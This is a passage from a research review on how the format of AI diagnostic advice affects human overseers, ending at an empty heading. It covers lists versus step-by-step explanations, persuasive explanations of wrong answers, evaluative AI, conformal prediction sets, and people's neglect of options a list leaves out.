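Their main reply is a statistical model that accounts for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct in each case. In it, the odds of a right diagnosis were about 2.8 times as high with the step-by-step explanation as with the list, and about 1.7 times as high as with the single answer. A radiologist with a 50% chance of being right using the list would have a 73% chance using the step-by-step explanation. Both differences are statistically significant, and they are the paper's strongest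 evidence that format itself matters.

How much this result proves depends on what counted as a correct list. Spitzer and colleagues normally count a list as correct if any of its five items is the right diagnosis. They also report that the AI was exactly as accurate with the list as with the step-by-step explanation, which is true only under that rule, where both score 16 out of 20. If the statistical model used the same rule, it counted three wrong first answers as correct advice and attributed the error to the format whenever a radiologist followed one of them. Even a statistical model that classified every first answer correctly couldn't account for how tempting each wrong answer was.

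Another adjustment weakens the result. The groups were small, and nobody measured the radiologists' skill before they saw any AI output, so one group may have contained better radiologists. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for experience, expertise, computer skills and similar factors, the lead of the step-by-step explanation over the list fell from 9.7 points to 3.9, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.9 to 11.7. Its lead over working without AI rose to 15.1 points. The paper gives the same adjusted figure, 7.0 points with a P value of 0.081, for two different comparisons, so at least one number in this analysis may be a misprint.

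A third analysis adjusted for time taken and for the length of both the AI's output and the radiologist's answer. It put the step-by-step explanation 4.6 points above working without AI and the list 4.8 points below, and both differences were statistically significant. But the format largely determines the length of the output, so it is hard to separate the effects of format and length statistically. The single answer averaged 63 words, and the other two formats averaged about 200.

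The radiologists followed most of the wrong first items they saw, even though three of the seven lists had the right diagnosis in second place, so a list of five gave little protection. It is still unknown whether the same radiologists would have rejected the same errors more often in another format. To find out, researchers could have the AI write one ranked list per case, with reasons, and vary only how much of it each group sees, so that the first answer is identical in every format.

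### What the list contained

The trial compared particular versions of the formats, and Spitzer and colleagues describe the list version differently in two places. They first write that it gave several diagnoses, "each with a short justification", but when explaining the results they write that it offered five possibilities "without providing explicit reasoning for each". *Medical diagnoses* (2026), a press release from LMU Munich, where several of the researchers work, warns that "unelaborated lists" can create misplaced confidence.

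The lengths of the outputs support the first description. The lists averaged 209 words, or about 40 per diagnosis, while the step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words. The radiologists therefore chose between one diagnosis with a full argument and five with a sentence or two each. The trial did not include a list with a full argument for and against each diagnosis, which is closer to what medical schools teach. The lists also lacked probabilities. Because the trial tested the weakest kind of list, we can't infer from it how a list with probabilities and evidence would perform.

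Spitzer and colleagues attribute the success of step-by-step reasoning to radiologists spotting flaws in it, but there is also evidence against this explanation. Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning followed 30% of wrong answers, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw a single answer with almost no reasoning. Flawed reasoning didn't make them more suspicious either. They accepted correct diagnoses in 94% of cases when the explanation was faulty and 91% when it was correct. In the other two formats, faulty explanations lowered acceptance of correct diagnoses, by 9 percentage points for the single answer and 13 for the list. These percentages come from few cases, but they suggest that step-by-step reasoning did more to make radiologists accept diagnoses than to help them judge whether they were right.

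### Explanations persuade people of right and wrong answers

Other experiments have found that explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's answers, including wrong ones. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) draw this conclusion in *Towards the New XAI* from earlier work, including *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* by Bansal and colleagues (2021). Explanations can raise the joint accuracy of people and AI when the AI is right and lower it when the AI is wrong.

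The clearest measurement comes from skin images. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images with and without AI help. They chose the images so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two in every format. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw a written explanation from a language model. Two further groups saw a heat map of the image or similar pictures. The AI's answers came from a separate image classifier, so asking for an explanation didn't change them, which removes the main problem with the radiology trial.

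The AI's answer and confidence raised accuracy by 8.6 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 14.6 when it was wrong. The written explanation had the largest effect of the four displays in both cases, raising accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowering it by 21.1 when it was wrong.

Compared with showing the answer and confidence alone, adding the explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. Explanations therefore raise average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, since 6.5/(4.8 + 6.5) is 0.58. In this experiment the AI was right 83% of the time, and people with explanations did better overall, gaining 7.7 points against 4.8 for people without them. If only final accuracy had been reported, written explanations would have looked like the better choice for people who needed to catch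 errors, even though people who had them caught fewer.

One participant saw an image of an unusual but harmless mole that the AI had called melanoma. The language model, which had to justify that answer, wrote that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and the mole was somewhat irregular, so a layperson had little reason to object. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely contained invented features. More often, they applied real medical criteria to features that were only partly present, which a reader can't detect by looking for false statements.

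Xu and colleagues report that doctors were more resilient. In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, and wrong AI answers hardly changed their accuracy in any format. But without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. A physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would also look resilient on this measure. Medical students on the same task were more likely than physicians to be right only when the AI was right, which suggests that training helps. However, when physicians saw the AI's answer and written explanation before making their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points.

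The physicians also gained least from written explanations. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with explanations and by 25.8 points with the answer and confidence alone, a difference that chance could explain. Explanations did bring the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy, which could help an overseer decide which cases to refer to someone else.

Radiologists seem to be persuadable in the same way. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study that Jiyoung Song and colleagues published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers judged 100 chest imaging cases with suggestions from language models. Higher-quality explanations were associated with 21% lower odds of rejecting a correct suggestion and 71% higher odds of accepting an incorrect one. More expert readers had about half the odds of accepting an incorrect suggestion.

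In one of their cases, the patient had a fibrous tumour of the lung's lining, but the model suggested synovial sarcoma. Its explanation, which the researchers rated 4 out of 5, accurately described a well-defined lump spanning the lining and the space between the ribs. Four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. In another case, a good explanation of a correct diagnosis persuaded three readers to give up wrong ones.

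Song and colleagues did not assign good and bad explanations at random. A wrong diagnosis that fits most of the findings is easier both to explain well and to believe, so some of the association may come from the diagnosis itself. Still, the experiment on skin images, which did assign the display at random, found an effect in the same direction. The exception is the radiology trial by Spitzer and colleagues, where step-by-step explanations raised acceptance of right answers without visibly raising acceptance of wrong ones. With only four wrong answers in that group, the trial could easily have missed an increase.

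### Probabilities for every candidate

A list can also show the probability the AI assigns to each candidate. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) tested such a display on 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them qualified dermatologists. Participants assigned images of pigmented skin to one of seven conditions, first unaided and then with one of several kinds of help. An image classifier supplied either a probability for each of the seven conditions, a single probability that the patch was malignant, or similar images with known diagnoses.

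Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when people saw the seven probabilities, and the other two AI displays did not improve it. People took under 5 seconds on average to answer with the seven probabilities, slightly less than without help. They averaged over 16 seconds with the similar images, which they increasingly ignored as the test went on. So a full set of alternatives need not slow an overseer down if it is short and easy to read.

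The comparison was somewhat unfair to the single probability of malignancy. Three of the seven conditions count as malignant and four as benign, so a user can't tell from that number which of the three or four to choose. Tschandl and colleagues note that it might work well for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to take a biopsy. They did not test the obvious alternative of showing only the most likely condition with its probability. Their result shows that people can benefit from a weighted list, but it doesn't show that they need the whole list.

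The way people used the probabilities gives some reason to think that probabilities help them reject wrong answers. Those who changed their diagnosis nearly always switched to the AI's first choice, and they did so more often when the AI gave it a much higher probability than their own diagnosis. Those who kept a diagnosis that differed from the AI's first choice had mostly picked something the AI ranked second or third. A doctor who suspects melanoma and sees only "benign mole" learns that the AI's answer is different. If the screen also shows melanoma with a probability almost as high, the doctor learns that the difference is slight and has a reason to keep the original diagnosis. A list could plausibly help people reject a wrong first answer in this way, but only if it shows probabilities as well as diagnoses.

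Showing a probability for every condition fails when the probabilities are wrong. In a follow-up with 155 people, the researchers altered some of the outputs so that a random incorrect condition received the highest probability. The typical participant had gained 9.5 points of accuracy from the genuine probabilities but lost 6.3 points with the altered ones, and accuracy fell at every level of experience. Because these errors were random, many should have been easier to spot than a classifier's natural mistakes. The display still listed all seven conditions, including the right one, but the right one's probability no longer gave participants a reason to choose it.

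Experts who were confident in their first diagnosis were usually right and gained nothing from the AI, even when it worked properly. They still changed their minds about 30% of the time when the AI's first choice contradicted them. The least experienced participants tended to defer to the AI even when they were confident. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that confident experts should ignore the AI or leave it off.

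### Evidence without a recommendation

All of these displays tell the overseer which answer the AI prefers, if only by putting it first. In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argues that this is the source of the problem. Miller imagines two friends with excellent judgment, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to decide, confident or not, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you are planning to do, offers evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise, but never gives an answer. Current AI systems behave like Bluster, and Miller wants them to behave like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

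The argument starts from how people make decisions. Faced with something puzzling, they think of possible explanations, look for evidence, and settle on the explanation that fits. Good decision makers look for evidence both for and against each one. A recommendation interrupts this process because the person now has to work out why the machine gave that answer rather than, say, what is wrong with the patient. It also encourages fixation, in which people gather support for one hypothesis and neglect the rest. An ordinary explanation gives only reasons for the AI's choice and against the others, so it is little help to someone who finds those reasons unconvincing.

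Evaluative AI resembles a differential diagnosis without the ranking. The system may still help narrow the options to a manageable number, as a prediction set does, but it presents the evidence on each evenhandedly. Miller recommends it for important decisions that come up rarely enough for someone to explore the options, and for which a person is ultimately accountable. An overseer with hundreds of routine cases a day would not have time to explore the options in each one.

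In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to trust an AI's verdicts on factual claims or ask for more research. They could open the two documents behind each verdict, and they overwhelmingly named these as their most useful source, whether or not the AI was right. But they used the documents less when the screen also showed a written explanation, and returned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. People with more trust in the AI also relied more on its explanations. A fluent explanation of a wrong verdict could therefore make people less likely to check the documents that would reveal the error.

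Le and colleagues, who include Miller, tested evaluative AI directly. Their 302 participants, all laypeople, judged whether the price of a house was low, medium or high from six features such as its age and location. A simple statistical model supplied the evidence, using a quantity called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a feature *x*, it is

weight of evidence = log [ P(*x* if *h* is true) / P(*x* if *h* is false) ]

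A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. In the scan example, fever was eight times as common with infection, so its weight of evidence for infection is log 8, or about 2.1. Adding this weight to the logarithm of the odds has the same effect as multiplying the odds by eight. With logarithms, a person can add up the weights of independent features and see how much each one contributes.

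One group of participants saw the model's prediction and the evidence on it. A second group saw the same evidence but wasn't told the prediction or which price range the evidence was about. The third group, which tested Miller's proposal, saw the evidence on all three price ranges and no prediction. Each participant judged 12 houses, chosen so that the model was wrong about half of them.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Brier score |
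|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and evidence on it | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.290 |
| Evidence on the hidden prediction | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.295 |
| Evidence on all three price ranges | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.267 |

People who saw evidence on every option but no recommendation agreed with the model's errors about 21 points less often than people who saw a recommendation. They took no longer, at about 18 minutes for the whole task. Le and colleagues present this as support for evaluative AI. But agreement with wrong predictions fell just as much among people who saw evidence only for the model's prediction, without being told which option it was, though many found that evidence hard to interpret. Hiding the recommendation therefore seems to have been enough to reduce over-reliance. Evidence on the alternatives helped people accept right predictions, which they disagreed with 24% of the time, compared with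 41% for those who saw evidence on the hidden prediction alone. This made up for much of what people lost by not seeing the AI's answer.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. People shown evidence on all the options rejected about 20.6 more of every hundred wrong predictions than people given a recommendation, but also 6.6 more of every hundred right ones. If everyone who rejected a wrong prediction then chose the right price range, evidence on all options would give higher final accuracy as long as the model was right less than about 76% of the time. If only half of them chose correctly, as they would by guessing between the two remaining ranges, the figure drops to about 61%. With a more accurate AI, a plain recommendation would produce more right decisions, even though people would catch fewer of its errors. The model in the experiment was wrong half the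 time, which made evaluative AI look better on accuracy.

Although the group with all the evidence had a better Brier score, the average in all three groups was worse than the 0.25 a participant would have scored by saying 50% for every answer. In a second experiment, 95 other people explained their choices in writing. Those who saw evidence on every option mentioned it more often than the other groups did, and some noticed when two price ranges had about equal support. Recommendations tend to hide this kind of doubt, which one participant expressed as "Both medium or low could be viable".

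For one house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price, and strong evidence counted against a high one. Every participant who explained their choice with this display picked medium, but the price was high. The evidence came from the same model as the hidden prediction, so it contained the same mistake. Removing the recommendation gives people more room to disagree with an AI, but to know when to disagree, they need information that the AI has not misread.

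## Should the length of the list depend on the AI's uncertainty?

Every list in the radiology trial by Spitzer and colleagues had five items, however sure GPT-4 was. A list could instead shrink to one item when the AI is confident and grow when it isn't, so its length also shows the overseer how uncertain the AI is. In an experiment with the public, people did better with lists of this kind than with fixed lists of three when there were few possible answers, apparently in large part because they did so well when the list had only one item. With a thousand possible answers, some lists grew too long to help.

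### How conformal prediction sets the length

Conformal prediction sizes prediction sets so that they contain the right answer as often as the designer chooses, on average. Hullman and colleagues describe the common "split" version, which needs a trained model and a separate batch of calibration cases with known answers. A typical procedure is:

1. Run the AI on each calibration case and record the probability it gives to the right answer.
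2. Subtract that probability from 1 to get the case's score. The score is high when the AI gave the truth a low probability.
3. Sort the *n* scores from smallest to largest. The cut-off is the score in position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up, where α is the error rate the designer will accept.
4. For a new case, list every answer whose own score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the cut-off.

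Suppose a designer has 99 calibration cases and wants 90% coverage. The cut-off is the 90th smallest score, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that score is 0.80, the list keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.20. For the scan with the suspicious shadow, the list includes benign (0.45) and infection (0.30) but not cancer (0.15). If the AI had given benign a probability of 0.85, the list would have had one item.

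The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. Specifically, the new and calibration cases must be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change their probabilities. The score of the new case's right answer is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being in the lowest 90. A score in the lowest 90 is no higher than the cut-off, so the right answer is on the list.

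This argument doesn't require the AI's probabilities to be calibrated, which is useful because language models can be overconfident. If an AI is often confidently wrong, its calibration cases include many high scores, which raise the cut-off and lengthen the lists. But the probabilities have to differ between easy and hard cases. If a model gives almost the same confidence every time, as GPT-5.6-sol did in Sánchez's test, there is little basis for making some lists longer than others.

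### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% coverage is an average across cases, and coverage for a particular case can be far lower. If the AI's probabilities for the scan are accurate, the list "benign, infection" has only a 75% chance of containing the truth. Higher coverage on easier cases keeps the average at 90%. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes wrongly describe the guarantee as applying to each patient individually. No method can guarantee coverage for every individual case without further assumptions about the data.

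Average coverage can hide a serious weakness. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) tested a standard method on images of organs from CT scans. The method met its overall coverage target, but its coverage fell short where uncertainty was highest. It listed two or more organs for only 10 of 17,778 images, so an overseer using it would almost never have seen an alternative.

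Like final accuracy, coverage ignores how harmful each error is, so the 90% list leaves out cancer even though its probability is three times the threshold for a biopsy. Another common way to score an answer is to add its probability to those of all the answers ranked above it, which gives 0.45 for benign, 0.75 for infection and 0.90 for cancer. If calibration on this scale produced a cut-off of 0.92, cancer would stay on the list. The two lists would have the same 90% guarantee but could lead to opposite decisions about the biopsy. A designer could prevent the omission by always listing cancer when its probability exceeds 5%. Adding items can't lower coverage, so the guarantee would still hold, but the lists would be longer.

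The guarantee holds for any number of calibration cases, but only as an average over all the batches a designer might have drawn. With 99 independent cases, a particular clinic's coverage will typically be within about three percentage points of 90%. With nine, the cut-off is the largest score, and the clinic's true coverage has a 13% chance of being below 80%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the guarantee may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on too few calibration cases.

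### Variable lists and fixed lists

Varying the length can help even if the average length stays the same. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extreme kinds of reader. An expert who always recognises the right answer is right whenever the list contains it, whatever the length. Someone who picks an item at random does better with short lists. At 95% coverage, the random reader is right about 32% of the time if every list has three items, but 57% of the time if half the lists have one item and half have five. Most real overseers are between these extremes.

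*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested lists of varying length on 450 people recruited online. The three tasks were to name an object after seeing a photograph for 0.22 seconds, pick the emotion in a Reddit comment, and pick the type of thing that a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. The first task had 20 possible answers and the others had ten each. For each task, 50 people worked without AI, 50 saw the AI's top three answers, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set. The researchers chose the cut-off so that both kinds of list would contain the right answer about equally often, and told people how often that was. They hid the AI's ranking and probabilities in both formats.

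| Task | Coverage of three-item lists | Coverage of variable lists | Average length of variable lists | Advantage of variable lists (effect size) | AI's first answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.5 | 83.3% |
| Emotions | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 0.4 | 67.2% |
| Names | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 0.7 | 91.1% |

The effect size is the difference in average accuracy divided by the typical spread between people. For emotions, people were right 59.1% of the time with variable lists and 55.4% with fixed ones, an effect size of 0.4. The accuracy advantage was statistically significant in all three tasks. Variable lists had no consistent effect on speed.

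The variable lists helped most when they had only one item. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with a version that produced fewer one-item lists, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. Part of the advantage therefore came from showing people a single answer. No group saw a single answer every time, so we can't tell how much the longer lists contributed.

On emotions and names, the AI's first answer was right more often than the people it helped, so using the AI alone would have been better if accuracy were the only aim. On objects, even people without help were right more often than the AI on average. But on the kinds of object the AI recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people tended to do worse with its lists than without them.

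People seemed to trust the variable lists about the right amount. In the object task, for example, they chose an answer from the list 95% of the time, and the lists contained the right answer 94% of the time. But the two rates would be just as close if people had ignored the list in a random 5% of cases, so the match isn't evidence that they noticed which lists were wrong.

One-item lists can also hide the AI's confident mistakes. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) points out that conformal prediction doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy for one-item lists, because the coverage target applies to lists of all lengths together. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of AI models for cancer analysis, uses the "rescue rate", which is how often the list still contains the right answer when the AI's first answer is wrong. This measure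 is more relevant to an overseer looking for errors.

Cresswell and colleagues' figures give a rough estimate of this rate, assuming every list included the AI's first answer. For objects, the first answer was wrong in 16.7% of cases. The variable lists contained the right answer in 65% of those cases (10.8 of the 16.7 points), and the three-item lists did in 70%. For emotions, the rescue rates were 75% and 83%. The variable lists made people more accurate overall, even though they offered the right alternative slightly less often when the AI's first answer was wrong.

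### Choosing among a thousand labels

Variable-length lists did less well in a task with far more possible answers. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 labels. One group had no AI. The others saw the AI's first answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a conformal set with a 95% coverage target, ordered by likelihood but shown without probabilities.

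Twelve of each person's 16 images were heavily blurred or had artificial snow or frost added. The calibration images had none of these, so the conformal guarantee no longer applied. The sets still contained the right answer for most of the corrupted images the researchers chose. The researchers also sorted the images by how hard they were for the AI and by set length. The table gives people's estimated accuracy and, in brackets, the share of images for which the display contained the right answer.

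| Images | Average length of set | First answer only | Ten-item list | Variable set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 55.6% (40%) | 64.5% (100%) | 74.2% (90%) |
| Corrupted, easy | 5 or 28 | 89.6% (100%) | 85.7% (100%) | 79.5% (100%) |
| Corrupted, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 16.9% (0%) | 36.3% (60%) | 45.1% (90%) |
| Corrupted, hard, longer sets | 91 | 40.9% (10%) | 30.1% (20%) | 51.1% (90%) |

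Zhang and colleagues' results follow image difficulty more closely than corruption, though their summary describes sets as a disadvantage on uncorrupted images and an advantage on corrupted ones. Sets did worst on easy corrupted images and best on hard ones. Among hard uncorrupted images, people with sets averaging eight items seemed to do better than people with ten-item lists, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Accuracy on such images was only 52.8% when the sets averaged about 51 items.

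The sets' advantage on hard corrupted images probably came mostly from including the right answer more often. They included it for 90% of these images, while the ten-item lists included it for only 60% of the images with shorter sets and 20% of the images with longer ones. A fixed-length list long enough to reach 90% might have worked just as well.

People without AI labelled 52.2% of the images in the last row correctly, so the sets, which averaged 91 items, did not help. Showing the AI's first answer, which was wrong for nine of the ten images, lowered accuracy by about 11 points, and showing the ten-item list lowered it by 22. People who saw only one answer more often reported searching the full menu of labels for a better one. A list of only wrong answers may therefore mislead people more than a single wrong answer, perhaps because it looks like the result of a thorough search. But each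 category had only ten images, so a few unusual ones could have influenced this result.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Cresswell and colleagues compared lists with nearly equal coverage and hid the order and probabilities in both. With at most 20 possible answers, their variable lists averaged fewer than three items. Zhang and colleagues compared sets without probabilities to shorter lists with probabilities, and coverage often differed. On easy corrupted images, where both formats always contained the right answer, people did six points better with the ten-item list. Length alone can't explain this gap, because half of those images had sets averaging five items, and results were similar for shorter and longer sets. As Zhang and colleagues suggest, the missing probabilities are a likely cause. Neither experiment tested a variable list with a probability for each item.

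### Deciding from a list without probabilities

Suppose two doctors see the set "benign, infection" without probabilities and know that the average coverage is 90%. One treats the two listed answers as equally likely and ignores everything else, so she sees no reason for a biopsy. The other knows that benign causes are three times as common as infections, so he gives benign 67.5%, infection 22.5% and all other causes 10%. He orders a biopsy if cancer could account for more than half of that 10%.

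Hullman and colleagues describe both strategies as plausible ways to use a set, but conclude that the best use is undefined because the set and its coverage don't determine which strategy leads to less harm on average. A doctor who had seen thousands of earlier sets and their outcomes could learn how likely each diagnosis is when a given set appears, but would then be working out probabilities that the designer had removed.

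The best reply is that some decision makers don't need the probabilities. Hullman and colleagues describe a 2025 proof by Kiyani and colleagues of the best strategy for people who know only the set and its coverage and want to limit the worst that can happen. The strategy is to find each action's worst outcome across the listed answers, then choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the scan example, if cancer is on the list, waiting could do 19 units of harm and a biopsy at most 1, so the doctor orders the biopsy. If cancer isn't on the list, a biopsy could only do harm, so the doctor waits.

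This strategy suits a doctor who has to rule out dangerous conditions before giving a risky drug. However, it leads to needless biopsies whenever the list includes a very unlikely cancer, and it doesn't protect against answers that the list omits. With the 90% list, the cautious doctor would send home a patient who has a 15% chance of cancer. Anyone who wants to guard against the worst case therefore needs much higher coverage, which means longer lists and more needless biopsies.

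Newer theory tries to make the answers on a list depend on the harm each mistake would do. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) does this by deriving the best decision rule together with the best sets for that rule. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the approach to outcomes that depend on the action. A biopsy doesn't change whether a shadow is cancer, but a treatment affects whether the patient recovers, so the set of possible outcomes has to take the treatment into account.

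### Requiring people to choose from the list

Some designers go further and stop people from choosing anything outside the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested this on 2,751 people who identified objects in distorted photographs, with 16 possible answers. Some could choose only from the set, while others could also select "Other" and give a different answer. Without help, people were right 76.0% of the time, and the AI's first answer was right 84.8%.

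People who had to choose from the set were more accurate than people who could choose an answer outside it, at every coverage level worth considering. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez examined the answers of people who could choose outside the set. These people found the right answer outside the set less often than they gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one. This comparison makes the freedom to choose look worse than it was, because the wrong answers include wrong items picked from the set, which a restriction can't prevent. The difference in accuracy between the two groups doesn't have this problem.

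A forced choice prevents the overseer from rejecting the whole list. In the scan example, a doctor who had to choose between benign and infection would be wrong in at least a quarter of such cases, however strong the other evidence was. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) measures this harm as the share of cases in which a person would have been right without the system but is wrong with it.

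Designers can estimate this harm before anyone uses the system. The calculation assumes that a person who finds the right answer on a long list would also find it on any shorter list that contains it. The harm is then the share of cases in which people are right without help but the list omits the right answer. If people alone are right in 76 of 100 cases and the lists omit the answer in 3 of those 76, the harm is 3%. Designers can choose list lengths that keep the harm below a limit, though Straitouri and colleagues found that reducing harm can lower average accuracy. Nobody can verify the assumption directly. Experiments can test a weaker version, but it gives only a range for the harm.

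Restricting people's options has also worked for a series of decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing a wildfire. An AI scored every possible move, and players could choose the top move or any move that scored nearly as well. How close a score had to be determined the length of each list. The researchers chose the cutoff that gave players the best results in trial games, so the lists have no coverage guarantee. Players with restricted choices did about 30% better than players on their own and just over 2% better than the AI alone, so most of their improvement came from the AI.

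### Specialists and language models

Most of these experiments used members of the public, who may need a shortlist more than specialists do. Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, tested sets on cardiologists reading recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Sets significantly improved their accuracy, with an effect size of 0.53 in complex cases and 0.67 among cardiologists with less than ten years of experience. Adding case-specific written explanations improved accuracy further. So specialists can benefit from sets, but these figures don't separate the effect of varying the list's length from the effect of offering alternatives at all.

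Specialists may also find some of the listed items implausible. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets with the labels several experts had given the same images of cervical cells. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones. Designers can build sets to make people more accurate rather than to reach a coverage target. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) cites one such method, whose sets made people more accurate than standard conformal sets did.

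Language models pose a further difficulty because they often answer open questions, for which they have to propose the candidates themselves. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) applies conformal prediction to multiple-choice questions, where the model can score every option. In an open question, a cut-off can't restore an answer the model didn't propose. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lists contained the right answer to only 68.5% of open medical exam questions, so trimming them could not produce lists with 90% coverage. A designer would first have to get more candidates, for example by combining several independent lists, and then decide how many to show.

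## How do the order of a list and what it leaves out affect its reader?

Some of the lists a language model gives its overseer will omit the right answer. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people give too little weight to whatever a list omits, even when the list has a line for "other". Fingerprint examiners, who have worked with machine-ranked candidates for decades, have found that the order of the items can also mislead.

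### Branches missing from a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe their 1978 experiment with a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh line covered all other problems. Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged on each line. Two other groups did the same with trees that were missing three of the six branches. The researchers warned every group that the listed categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

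Students who saw the full tree gave the starting system, the ignition and mischief a combined 39.0%, and gave "other" 7.8%. Students who didn't see those three branches should therefore have given "other" 46.8%, but they gave it 14.0%. Most of the missing share went to the causes they could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

| Who judged, and which branches were missing | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have become | What people gave it |
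|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which seems a little harsh. With the same three branches missing, the students moved only 6 of the 39 missing points (16%) to "other", while the mechanics moved 41% of theirs. Still, only 29 mechanics took part, and they overlooked more than half of what was missing.

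In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures of any kind less likely. An overseer who reads an AI's incomplete list of a program's possible faults might likewise underestimate the chance of an unlisted fault and the chance that the program has any fault.

These results show that people's estimates were inconsistent, but not which group was closer to the truth, because the estimates were compared with other people's guesses rather than repair records. The students may also have assumed that a diagram of major causes would be missing none of them. A reader of an AI's list has a better reason to assume this, since a competent AI leaves out the answers it considers least likely, whereas the experimenters had removed something as ordinary as a faulty ignition. But an AI sometimes leaves out a likely answer too, and the assumption then keeps the reader from noticing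 the error.

Spitzer and colleagues cite the fault-tree research to suggest that a list of five diagnoses seems more complete than a shorter one. The comparison above can't establish that, because the shorter trees were also the ones with causes missing.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In standard probability theory, an event has the same probability however one describes it. In support theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions, so two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description has a support, *s*, which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. When someone weighs hypothesis *A* against hypothesis *B*,

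judged probability of *A* = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

If *A* covers two separate possibilities, *A*₁ and *A*₂, then naming them usually adds support:

*s*(*A*) ≤ *s*(*A*₁) + *s*(*A*₂)

One group put the chance that an American would die of natural causes at 58%. Another group judged the chances of cancer, heart attack and other natural causes separately and gave 18%, 22% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

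The same inequality explains why people give "none of these" too little probability. Suppose a doctor who saw every possible diagnosis for the scan would assign a support of 45 to benign, 30 to infection, 15 to cancer and 10 to everything else. The AI leaves cancer off its list, so it falls under "none of these", which should then have a support of 25. If the vaguer description reduces that to 15, the total is 90, and the doctor's probabilities become 50% for benign, 33% for infection and 17% for "none of these". Benign and infection both look more likely, although the doctor has no new evidence for either.

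Tversky and Koehler found that the excess is smaller when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities. A designer might therefore write "in 10 of 100 cases like this, the cause is not on the list" instead of "none of these: 10%". This may not help much, because people in the fault-tree study were already estimating how many of every 100 failures had each cause, and they still neglected the missing branches.

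In later experiments, naming only a few improbable members of a category did not reliably make the whole category seem more likely. The basic effect was stronger when people had to divide their attention while judging, and their separate probabilities added up to even more. This is a concern for overseers who review an AI's output in a hurry.

### Doctors and unlisted diagnoses

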